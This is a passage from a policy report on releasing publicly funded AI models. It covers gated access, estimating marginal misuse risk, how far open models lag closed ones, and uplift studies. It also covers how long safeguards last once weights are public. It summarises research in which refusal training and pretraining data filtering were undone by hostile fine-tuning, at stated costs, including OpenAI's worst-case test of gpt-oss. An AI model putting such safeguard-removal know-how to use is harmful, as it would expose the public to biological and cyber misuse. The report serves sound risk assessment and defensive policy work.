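Committees also work only when there are few applicants. NIH expects about 4,500 new dbGaP requests a year. If a committee spent 15 minutes on each of Olmo 3 7B's roughly 170,000 monthly downloads, it would need 42,500 hours a month, or more than 250 full-time staff. The real number of applicants would be lower, because many downloads are repeats. A committee like dbGaP's is realistic for a specialised virology model, but a popular language model would need automated checks, which NIH would probably not consider gated access.

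The two kinds of gate are becoming more alike. A committee that began by enforcing the volunteers' terms now also has some responsibility for protecting everyone else. Under the current Data Use Certification, NIH may refuse or stop a project that could harm the volunteers or seriously harm US national security, and it may also refuse one "for any reason".

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is building an AI platform called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine to speed up that work. Carter and Olsen write in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that users will face stricter checks as they request riskier data or tools. The same checks will also protect human genomes, clinical data and companies' secrets. Other safeguards will apply after users gain access, possibly including an AI agent that monitors for suspicious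 use.

CEPI's plan is not independent support for NTI's framework, because Sarah Carter co-wrote both documents and the charity Sentinel Bio backed both projects. The platform is also at an early stage, so we can't yet tell from it whether such a gate works. But CEPI's approach makes sense, because it needs contracts and identity checks to protect clinical data anyway and can use them against misuse with little extra work. A public team that already holds patient data could do the same.

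### Who gets left out

The main objection to gated access is that it favours people who already have advantages. A professor at a famous university has the institutional email address, publications and grant that NTI checks for, while a talented student in Nairobi may have none of them. dbGaP would not accept an application from a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard. Carter and Butchello's interviewees repeatedly warned that tests of legitimacy tend to favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

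Some people may also not want to apply for access. One interviewee said scientists may be reluctant to identify themselves if their research interests could make them targets for intimidation or funding cuts. Others thought foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by the US government. This is a concern for public funders because gated access gives a government agency a list of who is studying what.

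Flexible rules would help the student in Nairobi, but they also have drawbacks. Bloomfield and colleagues report complaints that NIH's committees can be slow, obscure and apparently arbitrary, and that applicants have little chance of a successful appeal. They want deadlines and an independent appeals body. CEPI promises clear, objective criteria set in advance, but participants in its workshops wanted decisions about trusted institutions to depend on local circumstances. Clear rules make decisions easier to appeal, but a reviewer with discretion can more easily recognise a good scientist with an unusual career. A funder could use a published rule for most applicants and have a person consider those who fail it.

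Supporters of gates reply that open weights also exclude people who lack the hardware or skill to run them. Carter and Butchello therefore argue that a hosted model can reach more users than a public download. In their framework, anyone could use a hosted level 2 model without identification, so the student in Nairobi would need only an ordinary laptop.

This reply works well for people who want to use a model, but less well for those who want to study or change one. The host still decides which experiments to allow, and someone with confidential patient records or an unreliable internet connection may need the model file itself. Hosted access at levels 3 and 4 still requires users to prove their affiliation, so the student could be denied access there too.

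Under gated access, someone must pay for the host for as long as people use it, and verifying users at the higher levels takes extra staff. Carter and Butchello found that national laboratories were confident they could manage this, while smaller organisations worried about computing and legal fees. Without public money, a small university team might respond to a rule requiring gated access by giving nobody access.

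They therefore ask funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who follow the rules, and to pay for shared platforms where needed. An NTI presentation, *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025), made the same request of NSF and NIH at a National Academies workshop. With a shared platform, laboratories would not each have to build their own access controls, and users could prove their identity once instead of once per model. The platform would also put many dangerous models in one place, so it would need very good security.

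Academics also have personal reasons to prefer open release. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, whose author sits on promotion committees, reports that these committees reward published papers, open code and open weights. Most would not see a gated release as a comparable achievement. The committees took years to give credit for open-source software, so a young scientist who carefully manages access to a model today may be doing extra work that does nothing for their career.

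## How much misuse risk an open release adds

Supporters of open weights and supporters of gated access disagree partly about how much an attacker would gain from one more open model. Almost any capable model could help a criminal a little, but so could a search engine or a library. A release decision should therefore depend on the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information make possible.

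### How to estimate it

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for assessing how much misuse risk an open release adds. The assessor starts by naming a specific threat, including who would carry it out and with what skills. For example, the threat might be a gang that breaks into hospital computers and demands a ransom.

The assessor then looks at the existing risk, meaning how often such gangs succeed with the tools they already have. In 2026 those tools include powerful open-weight models. Next, the assessor considers existing defences, such as the security updates hospitals can install and the backups they can keep. Someone planning a biological attack faces different obstacles. Harvard's Belfer Center lists laboratories, trained staff, specialised equipment and DNA suppliers as barriers that still matter but are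 weakening.

The assessor only then asks what the release adds, by comparing what the gang could do with and without the new model. The method also covers how easily people could defend against the new risk and how uncertain the whole estimate is.

Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. Testers can easily skip the comparison with existing sources. For example, a tester might get a model to explain how a disease spreads and report this as a danger, although a textbook explains it too. A model can still add risk even when its facts are in textbooks, because it can look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which a textbook can't do.

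### Yearly harm and the wait for an equivalent

The harm that a release adds also depends on timing. If someone else would soon have published an equally capable model, the release only makes the ability available a little earlier. A simple model of this is

added harm = H × T

where H is the yearly harm the model enables beyond existing tools, and T is the number of years until an equivalent is openly available.

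Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model would raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by one in a thousand, and that such an attack would kill an average of 3,000 people. H is then 0.001 × 3,000, or three expected deaths a year. If an equivalent model would appear in four months, T is one third of a year and the release adds one expected death. If no equivalent would appear for five years, the release adds fifteen. If people can already download an equivalent, T is zero and the release adds no expected deaths, however dangerous the model is.

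H is usually much harder to estimate than T. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to convert models' scores on biology tests into an estimate of yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Its reviewers, including six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), gave their own low, middle and high estimates. The paper presents the exercise mainly as a demonstration of the method and says the underlying evidence needs to improve.

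H can also change after the release. It falls if defenders fix the weaknesses the model exploits, and rises if new tools make the model more useful to an attacker.

A short wait for an equivalent model limits the benefits of release as well as the risks, so it does not by itself favour release. If the wait is four months, withholding the model deprives other people of at most four months of use. The case for release is stronger when the substitute would match the model's dangerous abilities but not its benefits. For example, a company's open model might be as good at hacking as Apertus but be released without its training data. Releasing Apertus would then add little risk but still give researchers something they could not get elsewhere.

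### How far open models lag

Several groups have estimated how long open general-purpose models take to catch up with the best closed ones. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months for hacking. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

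AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a security expert. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested whether models could attack simulated computer networks without human help. In one 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

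AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no defenders, so the models would probably do worse against a well-protected company. The lack of defenders matters more for estimating H than the lag, because the open and closed models faced the same easy conditions.

Epoch AI compares models' general ability on an index that combines many tests, and it has a similar index for hacking. Its *Open-weight models* lists its estimates by date, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the estimate for hacking. Mozilla made its own estimate from data on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. An earlier estimate, in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, relied on other groups' data.

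| Estimate | Date | Ability compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| AISI | December 2025 | General | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates are fairly close, given how differently the groups made them. But a lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability if closed models have just improved sharply. In a joint British and American test of cyberattack ability, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). AISI also warned that its July result could not predict whether open models would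 match the unusually large improvement it had seen in two closed models that April.

One of those two was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected users because it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Five months after Anthropic announced it, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next open model was also strong at building cyberattacks. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they did not claim that the two models were equally good. Still, their account suggests that even a short delay can be valuable. By their count, trusted defenders had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

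A public funder can use these lags to estimate T only if its model is about as good as the best closed models. Most publicly funded language models are weaker than companies' open ones, so for them T is zero.

### Whether models help novices

The most direct way to measure what a model adds is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI systems can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but that larger studies are needed to confirm this. Two studies from 2026 suggest that how much a model helps depends on whether the work takes place at a desk or in a laboratory.

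*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts with only the internet, and the novices with models beat them on three.

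*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with only the internet on a series of tasks that resembled parts of a virologist's work. They did the tasks in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

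So language models seem much better at supplying knowledge than at making up for a lack of practice. That fits the Belfer Center's view that laboratories and trained staff are still barriers. But the laboratory trial is weak evidence that models don't help. Only about four people in one group and five in the other finished the series, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

The models in that trial are also old. If open models are about half a year behind, people could probably download equivalents by early 2026, so whatever help those models gave is now part of the existing risk. Newer models may help more. AISI reports that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that the danger had already grown. They wanted tests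 of whether a model can guide someone through the most important parts of a task, which would be more like the laboratory trial than a written exam.

In computer security, a novice may need less skill because the model can do much of the work. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Some open models are also very cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model was less capable. However, specialists ran these tests, so the results show what the models can do but not how much they would help a beginner.

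A funder should be careful about applying any uplift study to a particular release. Both biology studies compared people who had models with people who had only the internet, so they estimate what language models in general add, not what one more would add. To measure the marginal risk of a new model, a study should give the comparison group the best open model already available. If the new model is a national language model weaker than existing ones, people using it would probably do no better than the comparison group and might do worse.

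### National models and specialised models

A national language model such as Apertus therefore adds little risk in most fields, but may add more through the tasks it does best. For example, a model trained to write well in a language with few speakers might produce more convincing scam messages in that language than any other open model. A team should test the abilities its model was funded to provide, as well as running the standard tests for hacking and biology.

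A specialised scientific model, by contrast, may have no open equivalent for years. Suppose a public laboratory spends three years measuring how changes to a family of viruses affect their behaviour, then trains a model on the results. The model may be small and useless for conversation, but nobody else has the data. An open equivalent would appear only after another laboratory repeated the experiments and published its own model. In the invented example above, the same yearly harm added up to fifteen times as much over a five-year wait as over a four-month wait.

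If companies keep their best data private, a publicly funded laboratory may be more likely than a privately funded one to be the first to make a dangerous ability openly available. NTI describes data as a bottleneck for biological AI models and reports that companies increasingly keep theirs private. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND researcher Steph Guerra worries more about open tools and data, including those from universities and research institutes, because access to drug companies' tools and data is often restricted already.

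The wait also depends on what else the laboratory publishes. Zakaria (2026) notes in *Global Risk Index*, a RAND Europe presentation, that many biological design tools need only modest computing power and open datasets. If the virus laboratory withheld its model but posted its measurements, another team could soon train a substitute. Withholding the model would then protect very little, so the funder needs to decide about the data and the model together.

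AI may also shorten the wait. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that AI agents may become able to approximate some functions of restricted tools by using published papers and open software. That would be harder if a tool depended on unpublished measurements, but a funder still shouldn't assume it has the full three years.

The misuse risk is also different for specialised models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* explains that some of them could make deadlier attacks possible, rather than help less skilled people carry out existing ones. A study of novices would miss this danger because the people who could exploit such a tool are already experts. There are fewer experts than novices, but each could do more harm.

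For now, few specialised models may be that dangerous. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which summarises a report from the US National Academies, says that biological models had limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) points out that scientists have since used AI to produce novel viruses. But Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

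Funders should worry about models that are both hard to replace and useful for serious harm. The AIFS weather model might take years to replace, but its H is close to zero, so releasing it openly would add little misuse risk.

Genesis-Science-1 will be harder to classify. It is a general model, and stronger open models may exist by the time it comes out. But it will be trained on unpublished material from national laboratories, so it may be the strongest open model in the fields that material covers. The Department of Energy would need to compare it with existing models field by field, because an overall score could hide a single ability that adds to the misuse risk.

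### The Global Risk Index

The broadest survey of specialised biological models is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, produced in 2025. They found more than 1,100 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and predicting the properties of pathogens. They scored 57 of the most advanced on their misusable abilities, maturity and availability.

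RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools it assessed "Red", which means high concern. Several of these could help predict which mutations might let a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were rated "Amber", which calls for a closer look at each case, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous, which would be eight of the thirteen, were already fully open source. The index also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and its accessibility, which suggests that developers were not generally keeping their most dangerous tools private. A separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that only 3% had any safeguards.

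For a funder, the index is a good way to decide which models need testing, but it does not measure marginal risk. A tool can be rated red even if three others do the same job, in which case one more release would add very little risk. The score also counts availability, which makes sense for a survey of dangers already in circulation, but a team with an unreleased model should assess its abilities separately from its availability. Otherwise the model might score as safe only because nobody can download it yet.

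The index will also go out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old at the time of the research, and their developers were spread across 24 countries. RAND is now building a continuously updated version, with a calculator that lets developers estimate the risk of their own models. The calculator could help a university team without a biosecurity specialist.

### When small additions accumulate

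Critics of the marginal approach can reply that many small added risks accumulate. Suppose a funder supports 60 models, and releasing each one would add 0.25 expected deaths (these numbers are also invented). Each release looks acceptable on its own, but together they add 15 expected deaths, as many as the single model with the five-year wait. This is an argument for adding up the risks across a programme, which the marginal approach allows.

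A harder problem is that each release adds to the existing risk against which the next is measured. Under the example staged release schedule, a team could proceed if its model scored no more than five points above the best open model on tests of dangerous abilities. If ten teams in turn published models that each scored four points above the last, the best open model would score forty points higher, yet every team would have stayed within the limit.

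A funder could guard against this by also comparing each new model with the best open model from a fixed date, such as the start of its programme. But companies' releases may account for most of the increase in misuse risk since then, in which case the funder would withhold models that add almost no risk. To avoid this, it would have to estimate how much of the increase came from its own releases.

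Suppose ten teams are about to release equally dangerous models in the same month. Withholding any one model would make almost no difference, because the other nine would be available, but withholding all ten would keep the dangerous ability out of public hands for longer. One team can't do much about this, but a funder that supports all ten can decide for the whole group. A funder that supports only one would need to reach an agreement with the other teams' funders, as the NIH and the Wellcome Trust did when they set common terms for sharing genome data.

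Separate tools may also become more dangerous when combined. The Frontier Model Forum reports that AI agents can already do some of the work of choosing and running biological tools, which may reduce the expertise people need. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of CLTR says he expects that in the next few years people will put biology questions to agents, which will then call on a set of specialised tools. A model that only a few experts can operate today may therefore be usable by many more people later, when its developers can no longer recall it.

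This matters most for a model with no substitute. If equivalents are already public, withholding the new model would not prevent the combination, because an agent could use one of those instead. If there are none, a team that estimates H from what people can do on the day of release may set it too low. The team could also test the model with the best available agent and allow for better agents in the years before an equivalent appears.

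## Whether safeguards last once weights are public

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can train it to refuse certain requests, or leave dangerous material out of its training data. How much either safeguard lowers the risk of misuse depends on whether it still works once the weights are public.

### Why a release cannot be undone

A fix for an open model, like a security update for a web browser, reaches only those who install it. Most people install browser updates because they want to be protected, but the person a model fix is meant to stop can keep using the old version indefinitely, where the developer can't see it.

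Copies are also hard to remove. NTIA suggests that legal demands to take a model down are more likely to succeed against very large or popular models, which are more likely to run in commercial data centres, than against small ones. Deleting a file can still slow its spread, since most files posted online stay obscure unless a major platform promotes them, as GitHub told the agency.

Licences do little to prevent misuse either. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly forbids. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that developers will struggle to monitor open models, and encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release.

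Once a model's weights are public, a safeguard has to be in the weights themselves and hold up when someone changes them. Researchers call this tamper resistance and usually measure it by how much further training it takes to undo the safeguard.

### Refusals

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, on a huge body of text. Developers train them to refuse certain requests afterwards. A model that refuses to answer a question about a pathogen may therefore still contain the answer, which is why fine-tuning can bring it out.

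Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of whether safeguards last. In *TamperBench*, they tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. They then scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully and convincingly compliant), counting only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened against misuse.

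Earlier claims for such defences look too optimistic. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training (a step is one small adjustment of the weights). When other people attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted several hundred steps.

These scores measure how readily the models answer, which is only part of the danger. A small model may answer a question about weapons incorrectly. The 21 models had at most about 8 billion weights, so the result is better evidence of how fragile refusals are than of how much harm anyone could do with these models.

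### Models that never learned the material

The alternative is to remove hazardous documents before pretraining, so that the model doesn't learn from them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on an ordinary collection of text. For others, they first removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, which took out about 8% of the main collection. In a less strict version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones.

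The team then asked the models harmless questions about subjects close to bioweapons. It had to discard many questions from the standard test, because a model could score 46% by picking the longest of four answers. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance, though their general knowledge did not suffer.

The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid those later safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models any of the missing knowledge. This matters for a public model because hospitals and companies that adapt it could otherwise remove its protection by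 accident.

Ten thousand steps is not much for a determined attacker, though. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of reversing the filter at less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect the attacker's main expense to be good training text. Their own text came from a research project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly hazardous material might be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much such text an attacker would need, so the total cost could be anywhere from around a hundred dollars to hundreds of thousands.

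An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models then did well too. A model connected to a search engine could presumably find such passages itself. The team points out that a person could read them using the same search engine, so the model may add little. I would worry more about a capable agent that can read and combine hundreds of papers, which these models were far too weak to do. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text, stopped the models from using the supplied passages, but no defence held when the team combined its attacks.

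Filtering training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. Other groups that removed toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, while a model can learn rudeness from almost any part of the data.

### Whether filtering works on larger models

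The largest open models have hundreds of times as many weights as the ones in *Deep Ignorance*. In two 2026 experiments, researchers trained models of increasing size to look for a trend.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed either individual words and phrases or whole documents from the training data, and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. At the largest size, removing words and phrases left the model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth for removing whole documents. Undoing the word-level filter also took 13 times as much retraining as undoing a leading method for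 erasing knowledge after pretraining.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same widening gap in models of up to 5 billion weights. They also tested a method that is more useful to a funder that wants both an open model and a capable one. It adds small extra modules to a model and steers what the model learns about each sensitive subject into a separate module. The developer can then remove the virology module, for example, and get a model much like one never trained on the virology papers. One training run with four modules replaced five separate runs.

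It is unclear how well this would stand up to a serious attacker. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on only about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They say a better-equipped attacker would probably recover some of the ability.

A widening gap suggests that filtering would work well at keeping a large model ignorant, but it does not show how hard the model would be to retrain. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found the reverse in protein models. Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on a model with 70 billion weights, the size of the larger Apertus, let alone the trillion planned for Genesis-Science-1.

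### How well Evo 2's exclusion held

Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data, and outside researchers have tested this exclusion more than any other in a biological model. Two groups published tests of the version with 7 billion weights within about nine months of the model's release.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) retrained Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. As a control, they retrained another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. They measured how well each copy predicted the DNA sequences of 12 human viruses that neither had seen. The first copy did slightly better than the control, but the difference could have been due to chance.

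They also tested whether the model could predict which mutations help the virus behind Covid-19 escape the immune system, again without training it on that virus. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the original Evo 2 did no better than guessing. The retrained copy scored 0.59, and an existing tool built for this one task scored 0.8. Retraining therefore recovered some predictive ability, but much less than specialists can already get from the existing tool. The team only had the resources to work with short stretches of DNA, which may have limited the model's performance. They did not test whether the model could design a virus.

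Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that the effect of retraining Evo 2 on viruses depended on how closely the test viruses were related to those it was retrained on. After less than an hour of one graphics processor's time, a retrained copy could predict the sequences of a close relative about as well as the harmless DNA in the model's original training data. In two tests on more distant relatives, far longer retraining gave a modest improvement in one and no significant improvement in the other.

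They also tested how well Evo 2 ranked the effects of mutations in human viruses, using a correlation in which 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect ranking. Retraining for about 29 processor-hours raised the average from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of a protein model trained with viruses included. More worryingly, the team got 0.159 from the original Evo 2 without retraining it. Excluding viruses from the training data had apparently hidden some of this ability rather than prevented it. But 0.16 is a poor score for any model, and Wei and colleagues say the abilities they found are limited and not readily exploitable for harm.

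Neither group could measure how well Evo 2 would have performed if the viruses had been left in its training data, because no such version exists. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own protein models in pairs, one with viral proteins and one without, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering barely changed results on other proteins. As model size increased, the filtered models' skill at predicting the effects of viral mutations improved only about 36% as much as the unfiltered models' did, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%.

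That average is less reassuring than it looks because most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses. In the largest model, this was the only family for which the team could be confident that filtering had any effect on the task. Retraining that model on the missing proteins also restored the lost ability for only $47 to $79 of computing time, and a model about a fifth of its size needed roughly $15. The cost rises with model size and might eventually become an obstacle, but even a hundredfold increase, to $7,900, would not stop a well-funded group.

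All these biological tests measure prediction. No accepted method converts a better score into a probability that someone makes a working pathogen, and an attacker would still have to do the laboratory work. They would also need to know how to retrain a model, although the expertise required is falling. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that excluding data from training slows or deters attackers but does not block them, and that language models can now help people remove such safeguards.

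### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can assume that safeguards will be removed and test what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach the "High" danger level in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

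Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars of computing time, who could retrain the model extensively but could not build one like it from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they cut the model's refusal rate to close to zero without damaging its other abilities, then trained it to be as good as possible at biology and, separately, at hacking.

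The biology version improved a good deal, partly because it had stopped refusing requests. It beat o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", on only one of OpenAI's internal biology tests, by one point. It generally scored higher than the other open models, but usually by a small margin. The hacking version barely improved, and it could not break into any of five simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field, and the company released it.

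This is much stronger evidence than a refusal test, and the assumed budget is well above the sums in the filtering experiments. The comparison with other open models was, if anything, biased against gpt-oss, because the team did not give the others the same hostile retraining. The evidence is weakest on biology, because OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology from the pretraining data and the team did not test what would happen if someone trained the model on that material, an attack that worked cheaply on the protein models.

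The test also suggests that removing only some of the relevant training data achieves little. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. *Deep Ignorance* got its results by removing hazardous documents altogether.

### What a funder can ask for before training

A funder that wants hazardous data left out of training should say so in the grant, because removing it afterward means pretraining the model again. Filtering before training takes little computing power. In *Deep Ignorance*, the program that reviewed flagged documents used less than 1% as much as training did.

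For most public language models, this condition looks easy to accept. A model for Swedish hospitals or Swiss schools would lose almost nothing if its training data left out detailed work on making viruses more transmissible. It would still need refusal training, since filtering does little to prevent scams or abuse. I doubt that filtering would protect against hacking as much as against biological misuse, because most of gpt-oss's failures on the hacking tests came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, that a developer would want to fix anyway.

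Data filtering conflicts with full openness. Apertus and OLMo publish their training data so that others can check and rebuild the models, but publishing the removed documents as well would give an attacker a ready-made set for retraining. O'Brien and colleagues kept their removed documents private for this reason, and Maiwald and colleagues also withheld their models and retraining code. A funder that requires open data should therefore exempt the removed documents and ask instead for a description of the filtering rules and a confidential check by an outside specialist.

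The funder could also ask for a pair of smaller models, trained with and without the hazardous data, as evidence that the filter works. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering had no significant effect on predicting viral mutations in models below 650 million weights, so a pilot kept very small to save money might make a useful filter look pointless.

Before release, someone should then try to undo the safeguard using the removed data. A few thousand dollars of computing time would have exposed the weaknesses in Evo 2 and the filtered protein models, so universities may not need a budget like OpenAI's, which few could match. The grant should include money for this test and name someone outside the team to do it, because people who have spent two years on a model are not the best judges of how easily its safeguards can be undone.

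The funder should give a filter more weight when the missing data are hard to get. Anyone can download most viral sequences, so leaving them out mainly deters people who lack the skill or patience to retrain a model. If the data exist only in one laboratory, an attacker cannot restore the ability for $79. Maiwald and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both found that what a model learned about some viruses often carried over poorly to more distant ones, which suggests that the missing data would be hard to replace. That strengthens the case for Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal to restrict the most hazardous data.

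Filtering is least useful for a model built to understand dangerous viruses. Black and colleagues note that the same knowledge can help to design vaccines, so removing it could defeat the point of the grant. A funder of such a project might pay for a trial of Roland and colleagues' method, aiming to publish the model without its virology module and give the complete version only to approved scientists. Before publishing, the funder would need to see the public version withstand a much stronger attack than the one Roland and colleagues tried.

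## What restricted access costs science

If a funder gives a model only to approved scientists, science loses whatever work others would have done with it. That loss is hard to measure by comparing open resources with closed ones, because the two may have differed in value to begin with. Economists have therefore looked for natural experiments, in which an event opened or closed some resources but not similar ones. The main examples involve genes, laboratory mice and satellite images rather than AI models.

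### Genes that Celera sequenced first

Between 2001 and 2003, Celera restricted the use of genes that it had sequenced and the public project had not. Williams (2010) explains in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* that anyone could view the company's draft genome if they agreed not to redistribute or commercialise the data. Academics could use it for non-commercial research and publish their results, but companies that wanted to develop a product from it had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the data, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory, even though everyone knew that the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003.

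Williams compared 1,682 Celera genes under these terms with 2,851 other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers about each Celera gene and 2.1 about each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

These figures overstate the damage. The public project had started with genes of known medical importance, such as the Huntington's disease gene, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap shrank from about 0.9 papers to 0.3. Across all the measures and methods, Williams puts the loss of later research and products at roughly 20% to 30%.

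A more convincing test used only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and scientists' earlier interest in a gene did not predict its release year. The genes released in 2003 soon attracted as many new papers a year as those released in 2002, but years later they were still less likely to have a known link to a disease or other trait. The results are consistent with one extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of one year's research.

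The terms deterred academics even though they were free to use the data. One scientist told Williams that she wasn't sure whether the ban on redistribution stopped her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. Others may have hoped to turn their research into a product, which would have required a licence. A funder that gates a model could easily prevent uncertainty about sharing by stating whether an approved professor may share the model with students, and who may have a version that the professor has fine-tuned.

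Some of the missing research probably moved to other genes, so science as a whole probably lost less than 20% to 30%. Williams did not try to judge whether Celera did more harm than good, since competition from the company may have led the public project to finish sooner.

### Mice that DuPont licensed

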